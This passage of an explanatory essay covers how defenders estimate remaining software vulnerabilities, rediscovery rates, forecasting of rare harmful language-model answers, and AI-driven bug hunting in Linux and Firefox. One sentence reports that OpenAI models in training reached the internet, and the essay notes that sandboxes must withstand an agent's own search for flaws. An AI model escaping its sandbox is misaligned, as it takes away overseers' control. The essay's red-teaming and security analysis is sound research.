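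How much protection the sandbox adds depends on whether the attacker can tell when the viewer alone has failed. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets through the viewer and one in 1,000 gets through the sandbox. If the attacker learns something only when both fail in the same attempt, success takes a million attempts on average. If the attacker can tell when the viewer has failed and continue from there, it takes about 2,000. Anyone with a copy of the software can usually work on each layer separately.

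Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities in one web browser attack that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

After several thousand scans of Linux, it had found many ways to write outside the kernel's memory, some of which an outsider could trigger over a network. Linux's other protections kept it from exploiting any of those remotely. But when it started with an ordinary user's access, it took full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws.

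Carlini and colleagues expect protections to weaken if they mainly make an attack tedious, because models get through tedious work quickly. They have more confidence in hard barriers, such as placing the kernel at a random location in memory. That example seems doubtful, since Mythos Preview often used a second flaw to learn the location, and in one case the kernel disclosed it by design.

A barrier also has to cover every place a flaw might occur. Many compilers place a secret value next to an array and add a check that stops the program if an overflow changes that value. FreeBSD's settings added this check only to functions with character arrays. The array in its file server held integers, so the 17-year-old flaw had no such protection.

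Sandboxes can have flaws of their own, as the virtual machine monitor with the unsafe operation did. A sandbox around a capable AI agent also has to withstand the agent's own search for flaws, as OpenAI learned when its models in training reached the internet. No sandbox can contain a harmful answer from a chatbot, because the answer reaches the user through the one channel that has to stay open.

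## Estimating what has not been found

A sandbox limits the damage from unknown flaws, but an owner deciding whether to keep searching also wants to know how many are left. Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey insects in a rainforest, because their traps soon catch the common species but miss many of the rare ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' statistics to fuzzing, treating each test input as a captured insect and the behavior it triggers in the program as the insect's species.

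### Behaviors seen only once

The Good-Turing method uses the behaviors that turned up exactly once. If a fuzzer runs a million inputs and sees five behaviors once each, the chance that the next input will show something new is about five in a million. In general, the chance is about

*f* / *N*,

where *N* is the number of inputs and *f* is the number of behaviors seen exactly once.

This is because an input picked at random from the million has a five in a million chance of being the only one that triggered its behavior, in which case the behavior would look new to someone who had seen all the other inputs. If the inputs are independent, the next input has almost the same chance of triggering a new behavior.

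Even if the chance that the next input reveals a new behavior is only five in a million, a fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs per second would find one after about 200 seconds on average. The estimate doesn't give the number of undiscovered behaviors. There could be one that occurs on five inputs in a million, or 5,000 that each occur on one in a billion.

Most new behaviors, such as an unusual path through the code, are harmless, but they are worth counting because a tester who counted only crashes, and had seen none, would get an estimate of zero. If the fuzzer would register any vulnerability as a new behavior, the chance that the next input exposes one can't be greater than the chance that it produces any new behavior. A tester can therefore keep fuzzing until the chance of a new behavior falls below a target, such as one in 100 million.

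Coverage-guided fuzzers violate the independence assumption because they build new inputs from earlier ones. Böhme tested how much this matters by running AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were still reasonably accurate, and they improved as the number of inputs grew.

Böhme's claim applies only to behaviors within the fuzzer's search space. After curl's developers accidentally shrank the part of the program that their fuzzer reached, a Good-Turing estimate from new runs would have covered only the smaller part, and might even have looked better than before.

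### Two teams and their overlap

Capture-recapture gives an estimate of the total. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For software, two teams search the same program independently. If one finds 40 bugs and the other finds 50, with 10 in common, the second team has found a quarter of the first team's bugs. It has probably found about a quarter of all the bugs, so the total is around

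40 × 50 / 10 = 200.

The teams have found 80 different bugs between them, which leaves 120. The table shows how much this depends on the overlap.

| Bugs in common | Estimated total | Found so far | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 86 | 414 |
| 7 | 286 | 83 | 203 |
| 10 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 13 | 154 | 77 | 77 |
| 25 | 80 | 65 | 15 |

Luck alone could easily change the overlap from 10 to 7 or 13. A bigger problem is that teams with the same tools tend to find the same bugs. If the program has 200 bugs but both teams use a fuzzer that can reach only 80 of them, they would have about 25 bugs in common and conclude that 15 remain, when the true number is 135. Their estimate of 80 would be a good estimate only of how many bugs this fuzzer can reach.

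Dividing up the work causes the opposite error. Anthropic's agents each started on a different file, and the low overlap between their findings would make the estimated total too high.

### Flaws outside the data

Both methods extrapolate from what the current search has found, so they suit search-heavy flaws. A bug that a fuzzer triggers once in a billion inputs is much like one it triggers once in a million, so the more frequently triggered bugs are evidence about the rarer ones.

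An insight-heavy flaw leaves no such evidence. Before 2017, two teams could have tested a processor by checking its outputs, found the same errors, and concluded that few were left to find. Both would have missed Spectre, because neither was looking at the cache.

Comparing the bugs found by teams that work differently helps a little. If a fuzzer and a code reviewer find few of the same bugs, each is probably missing many. But a flaw that neither method can detect won't affect the comparison.

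### Forecasting a model's rare answers

A developer who tests a language model on 1,000 requests may want to know what will happen when users send it 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this even when the small test produces no harmful answers.

They start by measuring the chance, *p*, that each request gets a harmful answer. They can do this by sampling many answers to the same request, or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence. Then they convert each *p* to a score,

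−ln(−ln *p*),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect that the highest score will rise by about the same amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The table shows an invented example.

| Number of different requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
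|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

The number of zeros halves at each step, from eight to four to two to one. A developer who sampled a single answer to each of 1,000 requests would probably see nothing wrong, but the trend suggests that 100,000 requests would include one that works 10% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the rest must have been far off.

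More encouragingly, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases.

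The forecasts assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, and acknowledge that real ones may adjust their requests to the model. Someone who invents a new jailbreak sends requests of a kind the test didn't include, so the fitted line doesn't apply to them. A developer could use the method to decide how long to run an automated red team, but not to rule out a universal jailbreak.

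### How often two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery occurs when a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. It is the overlap in an unplanned capture-recapture study, and it also matters to anyone keeping a flaw secret.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted rediscoveries in the records of four software projects. It included only serious flaws, except in OpenSSL, where it also included medium-severity ones.

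| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

Ablon and Bogart (2017) published a much lower figure the same year in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They worked for RAND, a research organization that had obtained data on more than 200 exploits (working attacks) from a private collection built up over 14 years. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. The average exploit remained usable for 6.9 years after its discovery.

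Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Herr and colleagues counted any second report to the software's owner. Ablon and Bogart counted how many flaws in a secret collection later became public, so their data would miss a second finder who also kept the flaw secret. The collection also held flaws that skilled people had chosen to use in attacks, and these may be harder to find than typical reported bugs. Figures that the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues are consistent with this. Researchers rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two severity categories.

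Both numbers are unreliable. Herr and colleagues lowered their Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points, partly because some of the original duplicates came from Google's own fuzzer or from one person reporting a bug twice. Duplicates are also undercounted, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, and projects don't record every duplicate. For example, two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

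The RAND study had accurate dates for only about 127 exploits, according to Herr and colleagues. The blogger hboeck says that companies whose data supported a different conclusion may have chosen not to share it, and calls an assumption behind the 5.7% figure very dubious.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

Language models seem to have made rediscovery more common. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said the Linux kernel's security mailing list received two or three reports a week around 2024, about ten a week in 2025, and five to ten a day by early April 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct. Every day, the list also received reports of a bug that someone else had already found with a similar tool, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

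Another kernel developer, Greg KH (2026), saw different groups report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the kernel's documentation stated in May that several researchers using AI find the same bugs at about the same time, often on the same day.

These accounts show that duplicates are frequent but don't give a rate to compare with 12.7%. Having more people search would by itself raise the rate somewhat. One project does report a rate, with duplicates making up about 28% of the website flaws that Joseph Thacker's AI agent reported. That is higher than any rate in Herr and colleagues' table, but it covers different software and includes less serious flaws.

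These duplicates suggest that many people can now reach the same part of the search space. They don't show that Linux is running out of bugs. High overlap makes a capture-recapture estimate small, but the estimate is too low when researchers use similar models on the same code, as these researchers do.

### What rediscovery means for secrets

A person who reports a flaw usually keeps it private while the owner prepares a fix, often for up to 90 days. This makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in that time. Ablon and Bogart put the chance at under 1%, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. If the chance were instead 5% per day, someone else would have a 51% chance of finding the flaw within two weeks and a 99% chance within 90 days.

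The Linux kernel's documentation now requires people to report AI-detected bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret" in a message reproduced in *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*.

Bachmeyer (2026) quotes an objection from a participant in a discussion that Stanley (2026) opened with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. The participant argued that private reports let volunteers work at their own pace, while public ones add time pressure and help attackers. This objection is strong when a fix takes weeks, because a public report reveals the flaw to attackers who might not have found it themselves.

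Bachmeyer thought developers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, because someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar result. That is probably right for a bug that models find on most runs. It fits the OpenBSD bug less well, since only one of about a thousand runs found it. A better rule would depend on how often a model finds the flaw, which a reporter could estimate by repeating the search.

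Governments also keep vulnerabilities secret to use them for spying or law enforcement. In a stockpile of 50 flaws, outsiders would find about three in a year at a rate of 5.7%, and 11 at a rate of 21.9%. Even at the lower rate, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Neither rate comes from a government stockpile. Herr and colleagues removed a calculation about the US National Security Agency from their revised paper because no public research shows how the vulnerabilities it holds differ from others.

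A low rediscovery rate doesn't settle whether to keep a flaw secret. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of joint slides by Ablon, Herr and colleagues, gives two ways to read it. Flaws may be hard to find, in which case keeping one secret is fairly safe. Or there may be so many that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case fixing one does little good because an attacker can find another. By the two-team formula, a rate of 5.7% implies that there are about 18 times as many flaws as outsiders find in a year. If the secret flaws are harder to find than most, that is an overestimate.

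In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), Eric Rescorla doubted the long-term benefit of looking for vulnerabilities. The case for searching is much stronger if fixes noticeably reduce the number of flaws left. Frequent rediscovery is therefore partly good news for defenders. When attackers and defenders find the same flaws, each fix is more likely to remove one that an attacker would have used.

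### Mozilla's case that bugs will run out

In April 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, took the optimistic side of this argument in *The zero-days are numbered*, which concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

Its main evidence came from applying new models to Firefox. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla says it has seen no category or complexity of flaw that people can find and the model can't. This matters because flaws that machines miss have long benefited attackers, who can spend months looking for just one.

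Mozilla also says an elite human researcher could have found all the bugs. It doesn't expect future models to reveal flaws beyond human understanding, because programmers designed Firefox in separate parts that people can reason about.

A program that doesn't change has a finite number of defects, but people may not be able to find them all. The 271 flaws are ones that the model could find and engineers could recognize, so they are poor evidence about flaws that neither would notice. Even a flaw that people could find may go unfound for a very long time, as Spectre did.

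The jump from 22 to 271 itself shows how risky it is to extrapolate from one way of looking. Two teams that both used Opus 4.6 might have found many of the same bugs and concluded that Firefox was nearly clean. (Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the stronger model doesn't necessarily explain the whole increase.)

Bug-bounty records are another reason for doubt. In 2022, Lohn and Jackson saw no sign in them that human searchers were running out of vulnerabilities. Models may also keep opening new search spaces as they improve.

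Programs also gain new flaws as they change. Suppose programmers add 20 flaws a month, and the owner finds and fixes the same share of those present each month. The number of flaws levels off when the owner fixes as many as programmers add. That happens at about 200 flaws if the owner fixes 10% a month, and at about 40 if better tools raise the share to 50%. The number reaches zero only if programmers stop adding flaws, but memory-safe languages and proofs can reduce how many they add.

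### Firefox after the first sweep

Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs in Firefox each month in 2025, according to figures that Willison reproduces. The number rose to 61 in February 2026, 76 in March, and 423 in April, which was more than in all of 2025. Extrapolating from the flat 2025 trend would have predicted about 20 a month.

At least some of these were old flaws that earlier searches had missed, including a 20-year-old bug in the code that transforms XML documents and a 15-year-old bug in a common element of web forms. Clearing such a backlog should produce a spike in discoveries followed by a decline.

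Later releases don't show a clear decline. Firefox 159 fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them in the second-highest of four severity categories and none in the highest, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Mozilla released it on October 27, six months after the first sweep, with several times as many security fixes as in a typical month of 2025.

The numbers aren't directly comparable, however. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group memory flaws it found itself under one public entry, but now gives each its own. They warn that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. The old practice probably largely explains why a reader commenting on Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) found only three bugs credited to Claude in the notes for Firefox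 150.

Firefox releases have also covered less time each since the release cycle sped up in September, which makes 167 fixes in one release more striking. Mozilla was still using the latest models to look for bugs, so its searches may have improved between April and October.

The age of each bug would be more informative than the count. If most of the flaws Mozilla fixes next year entered the code within the previous few months, the backlog is probably shrinking and the search is keeping up with new mistakes. If each new model keeps finding 15-year-old flaws, many more probably remain. Even evidence of a shrinking backlog would apply only to flaws that current models can recognize.

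### Finding bugs faster than people can fix them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on its program to secure important software, describes a similar first sweep on a larger scale. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. Experts had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. If the rest are similar, the scan found almost 3,900 high or critical flaws.

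That estimate covers how many of the model's reports are correct, not how many flaws it missed. Scanning the same projects with a different company's model would help estimate the number missed, especially if the two models found few of the same flaws.

By then, Anthropic had told developers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the developers had fixed 75, or 14%. Anthropic says the number was low partly because the usual 90-day period had only recently begun, and that it may have missed some fixes. But some developers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. The finite supply of bugs does little for defenders unless they can make fixes and get them to users quickly. Schneier agrees with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, on that condition.

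Mozilla cautions in a footnote that as AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and their bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla therefore considers it essential to keep critical software understandable to people. Its argument that no flaw lies beyond human reach depends on this, so a company that lets models write code its engineers can't follow could not rely on that argument.
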